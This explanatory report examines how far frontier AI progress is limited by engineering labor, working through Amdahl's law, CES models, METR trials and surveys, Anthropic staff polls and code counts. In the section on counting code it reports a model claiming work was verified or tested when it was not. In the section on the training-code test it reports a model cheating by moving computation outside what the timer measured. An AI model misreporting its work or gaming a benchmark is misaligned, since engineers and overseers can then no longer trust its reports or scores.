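# How much frontier AI progress depends on engineering labor rather than compute or ideas

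## What it would mean for engineering to be the bottleneck

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each new model depends on a long series of experiments on how to train models better. Much of the staff's time goes into research engineering, which means writing the code for experiments and training systems, starting and monitoring runs, and fixing what breaks. AI systems now do much of this work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

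Cheaper engineering would not necessarily speed up AI progress in proportion, because research also needs computing power for testing ideas (experiment compute) and people who can tell which ideas deserve a test, what a result means and when to give up. Researchers call that skill research judgment, or research taste. Engineering is a bottleneck to the extent that progress would speed up if engineering alone got cheaper, with experiment compute fixed and good judgment as scarce as before. In the limiting case, engineering is free, and the question is how much faster frontier AI would then advance.

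### One turn of the research cycle

A researcher might suspect that a model would learn more from the same amount of computing if it saw its training data in a different order. Someone has to decide that this idea deserves a test ahead of many others. Someone then writes the code that reorders the data, debugs it, and starts a small training run on chips that many teams share. The run may crash overnight. If it finishes, the researcher compares the new model with one trained on the old order, and judges whether the difference is real and would hold in a much larger model. A good result leads to a bigger test, and after several of those the change may go into the training run of the next released model.

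Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorts this kind of work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same six categories to the company's own use of coding agents, meaning AI systems that write and run code by themselves. Most of the categories draw on more than one input:

| Phase | Work in it | What it mainly uses |
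|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to send resources | Research judgment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Research judgment, some engineering |
| Build | Code and datasets | Engineering |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Experiment compute, with engineering to monitor and repair |
| Analyze | Results of experiments, behavior of models | Research judgment, with engineering for tools and plots |
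| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Staff time of every kind |

Engineering includes more than coding. Anthropic counts infrastructure and the supervision of training runs as engineering, and uses "research" only for choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next idea. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, makes nearly the same distinction between "experiment implementation" and "experiment selection". The difference between coding and engineering matters because many of the available numbers cover only coding.

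Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe how a lab might divide its chips in a typical month. Most of the compute goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to debug the code, and ideas that work are tested at larger scales. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment, so there is little idle hardware for faster coders to use.

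*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate of how compute is divided. The researcher Josh You estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since "experiments" here includes all training that did not directly shape a public product, even big runs that led to no release. Either way, experiments compete for scarce compute, and faster coders would increase the number waiting for it.

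### Better software and bigger training runs

A lab can make a better model by using more training compute, the computing power that goes into the final run, or by improving the recipe (the algorithms, data and training methods) to get more capability from the same compute. The second is called software progress. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving that compute doubles efficiency. They report that between 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700.

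If engineering took less labor, researchers could test more ideas, or test them more carefully. This would speed up software progress but would not add computing hardware, so the effect on overall AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from software. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to software and about one third to training compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed roughly half each. Both splits are judgments rather than measurements. If software progress ran twice as fast while training compute kept growing at its old pace, overall progress would be 1.67 times as fast under Greenblatt's split and 1.5 times as fast under Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

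### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what better hardware can do for a program: speeding up one part can save at most the time that part took. If a part takes a fraction p of the total time, and it becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A researcher who spends half of a 40-hour week coding has a p of 0.5. An AI that makes coding five times faster cuts the 20 hours of coding to 4. The week's work then takes 24 hours, a speed-up of 40/24, or about 1.67. If coding took no time at all, the other 20 hours would remain and the speed-up would be 2, so the fivefold improvement already provides about two-thirds of the possible gain. Making coding a hundred times faster would give a speed-up of 1.98.

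The same arithmetic shows that the bottleneck moves as coding gets faster. After the fivefold speed-up, coding takes only 4 of 24 working hours, about 17%, and a second fivefold speed-up raises the overall speed-up only from 1.67 to 1.92 times. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once its staff began to push more code. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that AI handles worst to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

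The maximum speedup depends on p, the share of time spent on coding. If coding takes 30% of the time, making it instantaneous speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1.43; if it takes 80%, the limit is 5. There is little evidence for the popular value of one half. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, uses it because it is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, and admits to substantial uncertainty. Time tracking would provide better data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a metric for AI companies, but someone still has to develop and deploy the software and address privacy concerns.

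The formula also assumes that the work stays the same, but people who get a faster tool often take on different work. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about parallel computing, Amdahl's own subject. Users with bigger machines tend to run bigger problems, so the old division of time is a poor guide to what they gain. A researcher who could get code written with very little labor might test each experiment for bugs far more thoroughly, or build tools that would have taken too much work to justify before. Much of the dispute over engineering is about how much such changes are worth.

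### Three readings of "share"

A claim such as "AI research is 50% bottlenecked on engineering" could refer to the share of working time that engineering takes, the gain from slightly more engineering, or the gain from unlimited engineering. These three numbers can differ for the same lab.

Suppose a team's research cycle takes ten days. The team spends three days coding and three days choosing the experiment and interpreting the result. For the other four days it waits for the run to finish and, to keep things simple, does nothing else. Coding is therefore 50% of its working time. If coding became 1% faster, the cycle would shorten by about 0.03 days and the team would complete about 0.3% more cycles. Economists would say the elasticity is 0.3, meaning that a 1% change in this input, with the other inputs held fixed, changes output by 0.3%. If coding took no time, the cycle would last seven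 days and the team would work 1.43 times as fast.

Free code might also shorten the four days of waiting. If the team could check every run in advance and stop the hopeless ones early, which today would take too much staff time to be worthwhile, the average wait might fall to two days. The cycle would then take five days, and the speed-up would be 2 rather than 1.43. The other two numbers, coding's 50% share of working time and the elasticity of 0.3, would stay the same because they describe the lab as it works now. A lab could therefore measure both perfectly and still not know how much free engineering would speed up its work.

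The choice of formula makes a similar difference. Amdahl's law assumes that coding and other work are needed in a fixed proportion. Kwa's simplest model instead uses the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies inputs raised to fixed powers and so lets plentiful code make up for a shortage of other work. If coding takes half of the time, the two formulas agree about small changes, since coding 1% faster adds about 0.5% to output in both. They differ for large changes. Coding eight times faster multiplies output by 1.78 under Amdahl's law and by 2.83 (the square root of 8) under Cobb-Douglas. If coding took no time, output would only double under Amdahl's law, while Cobb-Douglas sets no limit, which is unrealistic. Economists have a more general formula, the CES function, that includes both of these and the cases between them.

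### What a fourfold uplift could mean

"Productivity uplift" is just as ambiguous. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic's first account didn't make clear what the fourfold figure measured, and listed several possible meanings.

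The most demanding of these is serial acceleration. A fourfold serial acceleration means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Coding tools alone would be unlikely to achieve this. If coding takes half of the time and Amdahl's law holds, even instant coding would only double the overall speed, so AI would also have to speed up much of the other work.

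Parallel acceleration measures how much AI helps by comparing it with extra staff. A fourfold parallel acceleration would mean that AI helps a company as much as quadrupling its staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge among the new employees. That is worth considerably less than having the current staff work four times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of extra engineers could double productivity within ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of building and testing. Similarly, an AI lab with four times the staff still needs the result of one experiment before it can design the next.

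One can also ask how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, but this can overstate the time saved, because people with AI do things they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same work. That is a very large speed-up on the task, but Anthropic offers it as an example of work that would not have happened otherwise, so the fixes did not free up four years of an engineer's time.

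The last measure, the fraction of code that AI writes, is a poor measure of time saved. If AI writes three of every four lines, the company produces four times as much code as its people type. But the engineers still have to explain what they want and check what they get, and the lines they no longer type may have been the easy ones. Redwood Research considers this kind of figure hard to convert into any of the others, and notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be worth far less than a tenfold serial acceleration.

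Of these measures, serial acceleration is the most suitable for calculating how engineering affects AI progress. Applied to engineering work alone, it is the engineering speed-up, and applied to everything a researcher does, it is what Kwa calls researcher uplift. The two should be estimated separately because they can differ greatly. Under Amdahl's law, if a researcher spends half their time on engineering, an engineering speed-up of 4 gives a researcher uplift of only 1.6.

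### The two camps

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that coding a hundred times faster would make research a hundred times faster. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, among the more bullish forecasters, reject the idea outright. The disagreement is about how much the slower steps limit the overall speedup.

Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, speaks for the camp that expects a tight limit. AI research consists of many different activities, some of them will resist automation, and in practice Amdahl's law often begins to bite at gains as small as twofold. (Newman later granted, in reply to critics, that this objection to AI 2027 rested largely on a misunderstanding of the forecast's milestones. The general argument about slow steps does not need those milestones.)

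The other camp expects labs to reorganize their research once code takes little effort to produce. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that software progress would be about five times as fast with a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but far faster and in many copies. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks a lab with fewer and slower staff would achieve much less with the same compute should expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to achieve much more. Their argument is about automating all research labor, including judgment, so it only partly applies to engineering.

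## How much AI has sped up engineering at frontier labs

Both camps need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up engineering. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from about 1.4x to 8x, and one test at Anthropic gives 52x. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things. Some is probably error, because most estimates are based on employees' impressions or counts of code.

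### Controlled trials

A randomized trial would be the best evidence. Researchers randomly choose the tasks on which developers may use AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took about 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by about 20%. METR reports an average error of 40 percentage points in their estimates.

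The slowdown result is now out of date. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2025 could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks (both at 50% reliability). The finding about the developers' beliefs is less dated. They had used the tools themselves on familiar work and still got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a reason to be wary of anyone's impression of their own speed-up. METR knows of no other study that has both run an experiment and surveyed the same people on the same measure.

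In late 2025 METR ran a second trial, but developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so a trial of the remaining ones would understate the gain.

Higher pay could bring some of these developers back, but it gets expensive. A task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without costs ten times as much when the trial forbids AI, and METR expects this cost to keep rising. Even willing participants have little reason to submit tasks that are only worth doing with AI, since they may be randomly assigned to do them without it. The resulting mix of tasks matches neither the work developers did before AI nor the work they normally do with it.

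### METR's survey: speed and value

Surveys cost less, and participants don't have to give up their AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked them separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work is worth to them, their team or their leadership because of AI).

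AI can speed up a week's tasks much more than it increases the value of the week's work, as an example from METR shows. Suppose an academic spends four hours, or 10% of the week, using AI to build a small website for a project, which would have taken 30 times as long without AI. AI doesn't affect the other 90% of the week's work. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the website is worth about as much as whatever else would have filled those four hours, AI has hardly changed the value of the week's work.

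The median respondent reported a speed-up of 3. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. It asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them, with the same skills but no AI, the team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR had expected the number of copies to exceed the number of months, since several people can't divide work perfectly, but this did not clearly happen. The fraction should have been roughly the reciprocal of the number of months, but it wasn't. The wording of the question alone can therefore produce a difference as large as that between 1.4 and 2.

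METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. These values rise much more slowly than the length of tasks that AI can complete.

METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. It recruited people largely through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part, so the respondents may have unusual views on AI. Seven of them claimed gains of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public output from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, but METR says they may also have overcorrected, or their work may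 be different.

However, the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a gain of this size. METR treats this as weak support because the answers varied enormously and employers get most of the benefit of the tools.

For frontier labs the survey is only indirect evidence. Most respondents work elsewhere, with publicly available models.

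### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In 2025, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, or 1.5 times as productive. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees estimated gains of 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, or twice the output, and a few very high answers raised the mean to about 2.5 times. In March 2026, a poll of 130 people about Mythos Preview found a median of 4 times.

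Mythos Preview was a much better model than Opus 4.6, so part of the jump in the median from 2 to 4 is presumably real. But the earlier survey included only 16 people, and replacing a few of them with other colleagues could have changed the median considerably. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it criticized the staff survey cited there for its small sample, coarse answers and framing. It considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a negative one.

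The March poll was worded better than its reputation suggests. Anthropic asked only about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which, taken literally, excludes the academic's website. However, METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now and how long those would take by hand, which would include work like the website.

Other results from Anthropic make a literal fourfold gain hard to believe. The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a separate survey of 18 employees. Only one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents,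 as had happened with the previous model. The weaknesses respondents reported included managing an ambiguous task for a week, verifying work and following instructions. These results don't strictly contradict a fourfold gain, since a tool can multiply output without replacing anyone, but one would expect a tool that good to come closer to matching a junior colleague.

Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. People had formed these impressions during their first weeks with a new and impressive model, and some respondents to the March poll were in much the same position when they answered.

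In that April system card, Anthropic said the fourfold figure was consistent with its own experience. It later wrote that it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR had shown that developers overestimate their uplift from AI. Anthropic still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

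### Counting code

Records of work are not distorted by engineers' memory or enthusiasm. Anthropic counted the lines of code each engineer merged per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

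The timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase. Output had been flat for four years and rose when the tools changed, and Anthropic doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. The size of the increase is a much weaker guide to productivity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. AI makes it easy to write long code and code that nobody badly needed. Outside the labs, too, the amount of code activity has probably grown far more than productivity. Developers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 on GitHub, the largest host of software projects. By mid-2026, they and their agents were making 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year.

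Claude's 80% share of merged code covers only production code that Anthropic can trace to the model. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure also includes scripts and experimental code, which matter at least as much for research engineering.

Engineers also have to catch errors that a careful colleague would not make. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The company's June 2026 system card lists 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or tested when it wasn't. In one case, it declared a rebuilt reporting workflow "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it. In another, while monitoring a new release, it called the release healthy and later undercounted the errors by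 a factor of 20. These cases are a small fraction of all uses, but an engineer who doesn't know which reports are false has to check many accurate ones too, and a count of merged lines doesn't include that work.

Success rates are a somewhat better measure of how much work engineers can hand over. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, which is a weakness. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days, which implies a roughly tenfold speed-up on this task.

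### The training-code test

Anthropic gives each new model a test similar to research engineering work. The model gets a program that trains a small language model and has to cut its running time as much as it can. The faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. The model can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again for as long as that helps. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

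These numbers describe the program's speed, so a score of 52 doesn't mean that the model worked 52 times as fast as an engineer or made an engineer 52 times as productive. The highest possible score depends mainly on how much waste was in the starting code, and Anthropic warns against reading the score as a speed-up of real training. Many people have already worked to remove waste from the code a lab uses for its largest models.

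The exact scores are also less reliable than they appear. In June 2026 Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the timing, and repeated the test on a single type. Opus 4 then scored 4, Opus 4.6 scored 31, Mythos Preview scored 61 and Mythos 5 scored about 70. The June card also lists Mythos Preview's original score as 42, although that model's own card has 52. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 33, well below its predecessor, apparently because it usually stopped after one more round of improvements and judged the result good enough. Anthropic excluded some runs in which Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation to where the timer didn't measure it.

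The trend is steep in both the old and the new figures. The test is good evidence that AI has become better than skilled people at engineering tasks where someone else has set the goal and an easy measurement shows whether a change helped. It doesn't measure how much of an engineer's week consists of such work.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI made engineering around 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and around 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the start of April. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, he raised his engineering estimate to about 1.75 and put the speed-up for all of a researcher's work at about 1.55.

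These are an outsider's guesses, which he describes as low in confidence and precision. He bases them on conversations with Anthropic employees and his own use of the models. He also believes that employees who have thought in some detail about this would put the figure for all work closer to 1.5 than to 4, but this is his report of their views, and no published survey supports it.

He defines engineering broadly, to include deciding which features to build, working out how the code should fit together, and coordinating with other engineers. This helps explain why his estimate of the overall speed-up is low even though he thinks many specific tasks now take 3 to 10 times less human time. If AI made just under half of all engineering work ten times faster and the rest no faster, Amdahl's law would give an overall engineering speed-up of 1.75 times. A fourfold speed-up would require AI to make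 five-sixths of the work ten times faster, including much of the coordination between engineers.

Like METR, Greenblatt thinks people now do more low-value work because AI makes it easy. He adds that AI-written code is sloppier and less reliable than what engineers would have written themselves, and that more often nobody fully understands how it works. He doesn't think this matters too much, because experiments usually run in small, self-contained projects where poor code does limited harm.

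His figures are also the only ones here that compare the labs. He expected Anthropic to be getting a larger engineering speed-up than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind, whose models he considered much worse at coding and at working as agents. But he wasn't sure which models Google DeepMind's staff used. He thought most of them might be using Anthropic's under a deal for computing power, in which case their speed-up could be a good deal larger.

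### Can 4 and 1.55 both be right?

Anthropic's median and Greenblatt's estimate for all of a researcher's work differ by a factor of 2.6, though both concern the same model at the same company. METR's results roughly indicate how much of this gap comes from overestimation and how much from a difference between speed and value.

In the 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their figure of 4 would fall to 2.7. In METR's 2026 survey, the median speed gain was 3 and the median value gains were between 1.4 and 2, so speed exceeded value by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. Dividing 2.7 by this factor gives a gain of about 1.3 to 1.8, and Greenblatt's figure of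 1.55 is in the middle of that range.

The close match is partly luck. The first correction comes from 16 developers using tools that are long out of date, and there is no particular reason to expect people to overestimate a large gain by the same factor as a nonexistent one. The second correction may be too strong, because Anthropic's question was supposed to exclude low-value extra work. Without the second correction, the result would be 2.7, well above Greenblatt's figure. Still, errors as large as those METR has observed are enough to reduce 4 to about 1.5, even if everyone at Anthropic was careful and honest.

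Time saved can understate the value AI adds because, as METR points out, it misses cases in which AI makes more valuable work possible. For example, a researcher who can now build a tool that used to require a specialist may gain more than the hours saved. METR's respondents mostly reported that AI increased their speed more than the value of their work, but most of them were not training frontier models.

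AI seems to have sped up engineering at Anthropic by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 in the spring of 2026, and 4 looks like an upper limit. The trials can't narrow this range, and the counts of code are much better evidence that engineering sped up than of how much. METR recommends surveying managers inside the labs with its value questions, which might give a better estimate.

### Since the spring

Models have improved since these estimates, but Anthropic has published less about their effect on its staff. It says in the June system card that it has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, including direct estimates of productivity, but withholds most of them for competitive reasons. It also says that AI mostly speeds up engineering execution and helps much less with research judgment. By September, when it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had stopped running the training-code test and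 its other automated research tasks on new models. It had also removed many of its internal measures from the public version of its August risk report.

Information made public in August suggests a larger speedup. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research and development, and that its staff heavily used Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding and other work. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a new internal test in which models try to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8% of them, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its research staff would reach 85%. Diagnosing problems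 is a large part of research engineering, so the spring estimates are probably too low for engineers who work with Model 2.

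## From more code to more research per researcher

A count of code doesn't directly measure how much more research a lab gets done. In a July 2026 note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa used standard economic formulas to estimate this from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone probably give a researcher uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The note is one person's opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did.

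For simplicity, the calculation assumes that every new line of code is as useful as an old one and that AI helps only with code.

### The Cobb-Douglas case

In the Cobb-Douglas version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. With this function, the best way to divide the week doesn't change when coding gets faster. People keep spending the same hours on other work and get the same amount of it done, so only the code term grows. If total code rises by a factor M, then

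researcher uplift = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa keeps b at one half throughout, but other values change the result a lot:

| Share of time spent coding before AI (b) | Uplift from 8 times the code | Growth in code needed for an uplift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.87 | 10.1 times |
| 0.4 | 2.30 | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 3.48 | 3.2 times |
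| 0.7 | 4.29 | 2.7 times |

The uplift is 2 if Anthropic's researchers spent exactly a third of their time coding. If they spent less than that, there is reason to doubt Kwa's conclusion, even if all the new code is excellent.

### Code per hour and total code

Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. The CES function allows other values, from 0 (code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions) to well above 1 (more of one easily makes up for less of the other). If researchers divide their time as well as possible both before and after AI, the uplift is

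U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

where g is the coding speed-up, meaning how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding.

This differs from M, because people may change how many hours they code:

M = g × (coding time now / coding time before)

Someone who codes 20 times as fast but cuts coding from 20 hours a week to 8 produces 8 times as much code. Anthropic published a figure for M and none for g, which turns out to be lucky. Had it reported that coding was 8 times as fast per hour, the uplift would be 1.78 at σ = 0 (Amdahl's law), 2.83 at σ = 1 and 4.5 at σ = 2, and one would have to know σ to get any further. When total code is 8 times as high, σ hardly matters. These are some of Kwa's results for b = 0.5:

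| σ | Implied coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Changing σ has two effects that nearly cancel. If σ is low, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers move their time away from coding. Coding must then have become enormously faster for them to produce 8 times as much code in the few hours left, and the hours they saved went into other work. If σ is high, extra code is worth more, but researchers would have moved time into coding to take advantage of it. Part of the eightfold rise then comes from more hours spent coding, so the speed-up per hour is smaller.

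Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so with b at one half, raising σ by 1 changes the uplift by only about 2%.

This cancellation is a coincidence that depends on one number from one quarter. If useful code had actually tripled, the same formulas would give an uplift of 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 1.6 at σ = 2. If it had grown 20-fold, they would give 3.4 and 6.0. The cancellation also doesn't reduce the uncertainty in b.

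### Could other work be a strict bottleneck?

Amdahl's law assumes that code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. If that were true and coding took no time at all, researchers who used to spend half the week on it could do twice as much other work. They would need twice as much code to go with it, and any more would be useless. In general, if coding took up a share b of the week before AI, code could grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − b). For an eightfold rise, that share would have had to be at least seven eighths.

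Kwa also infers that σ should be at least 0.5. At σ = 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast and take only 17% of people's time, and Kwa thinks the true speed-up is smaller and the true share larger. A σ of at least 0.5 would rule out strong complementarity between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

Some evidence supports the first premise. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time the staff actually spent, these estimates implied time savings by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13. In Kwa's model, a speed-up of 13 would put σ at about 0.7. Anthropic had a stronger model by the spring, so its staff may have had a larger speed-up. The second premise is harder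 to check without data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time.

The inference also assumes that researchers write only code that is worth their time. Someone who is confident that code can't replace other research work could conclude instead that Anthropic's staff produce a lot of code that does little for research, which would also fit the line count.

### Faster on the easy code

AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than work on code in which a subtle mistake could ruin a large experiment. Kwa's second model keeps the Cobb-Douglas relationship between code and other work, but treats low-stakes and high-stakes code as separate inputs that substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. In this model, the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up low-stakes coding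 27 times, it speeds up high-stakes coding 3 times.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up, low-stakes | Speed-up, high-stakes | Kwa's uplift | Uplift with time shares throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.62 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The last column corrects an apparent error. Kwa uses the low-stakes percentage as a share of time in the formula for dividing time, but as a weight in the formula for the value of the code. At this elasticity, the two are equal only at 50%. Using time shares in both formulas reverses the order of the results but barely changes their range, from 2.3–2.7 to 2.4–2.8. Kwa considers shares below 30% or above 90% implausible. A lower share would require AI to make writing the easy code more than 45 times faster, and a higher one would leave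 almost no time for work such as code review and large experiments.

Uneven speed-ups therefore reduce the 2.83 slightly, but not enough to undermine the claim that uplift is above 2. The quality of the eightfold figure is a bigger problem.

### Wordier code

AI may need more lines of code to do the same job. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) gives the example of replacing 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones, which improves the code but looks like a loss when measured by line count.

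METR's early-2025 trial gives a rough estimate of this wordiness. Ten of its developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines per task with it (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, for which Kwa's low-stakes model gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Under simple Cobb-Douglas, the two ends of the confidence interval give uplifts of 2.56 and 1.76. Wordiness alone could therefore bring the uplift below 2, but only if it is at least about as great as the trial's central estimate.

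Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by more than a factor of about 2. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the ones before, and if so, most of the later growth is real. Anthropic also reports that many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026.

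Even so, a factor of 2 matters. It leaves four times as much code, which under Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of exactly 2 before any reduction for unneeded code.

### Code barely worth writing

Some of the new code is for additional work that helps little. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Anthropic describes a surge in new tools, simulations and initiatives, far more than it can pursue.

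METR (2026) calls work like the academic's website, which people do only because AI has made it quick, a "Cadillac task". Its example is an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code). A document always takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so the engineer gets the most value by spending half the day on each. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

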